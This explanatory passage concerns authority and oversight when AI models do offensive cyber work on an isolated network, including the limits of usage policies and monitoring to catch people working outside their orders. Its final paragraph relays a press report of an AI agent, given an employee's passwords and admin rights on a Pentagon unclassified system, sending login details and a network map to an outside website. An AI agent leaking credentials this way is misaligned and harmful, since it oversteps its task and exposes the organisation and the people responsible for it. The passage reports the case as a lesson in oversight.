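Anthropic's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, but that meant only that such work would not break the company's terms, not that users had the authority to do it. The model on the isolated network can't confirm an order that a user describes, just as a model on Anthropic's own servers can't confirm that a hospital has agreed to a security test.

The agency has to keep the second analyst away from the first analyst's target. It can give the attack team its own accounts and use the network's monitoring to look for people working outside their orders. The clearance is still necessary because the target and methods are secret, but it doesn't test what someone would do with an offensive tool.

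Monitoring can also fail. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude з правами адміна*, which relays a Wired report, an employee of the consulting firm Accenture used his personal account to connect an AI agent to a system on the Pentagon's unclassified network so that it could help him write code. He gave the agent his passwords and administrator rights, and it sent login details and a map of the network to an outside website. It is unclear whether he held a clearance. Accenture says its own investigation found the accusations groundless, but it did not deny that the incident happened. Contractors must report such problems within 72 hours, but Wired's sources said that Accenture at first did not report this one and that the weakness remained open for two months.
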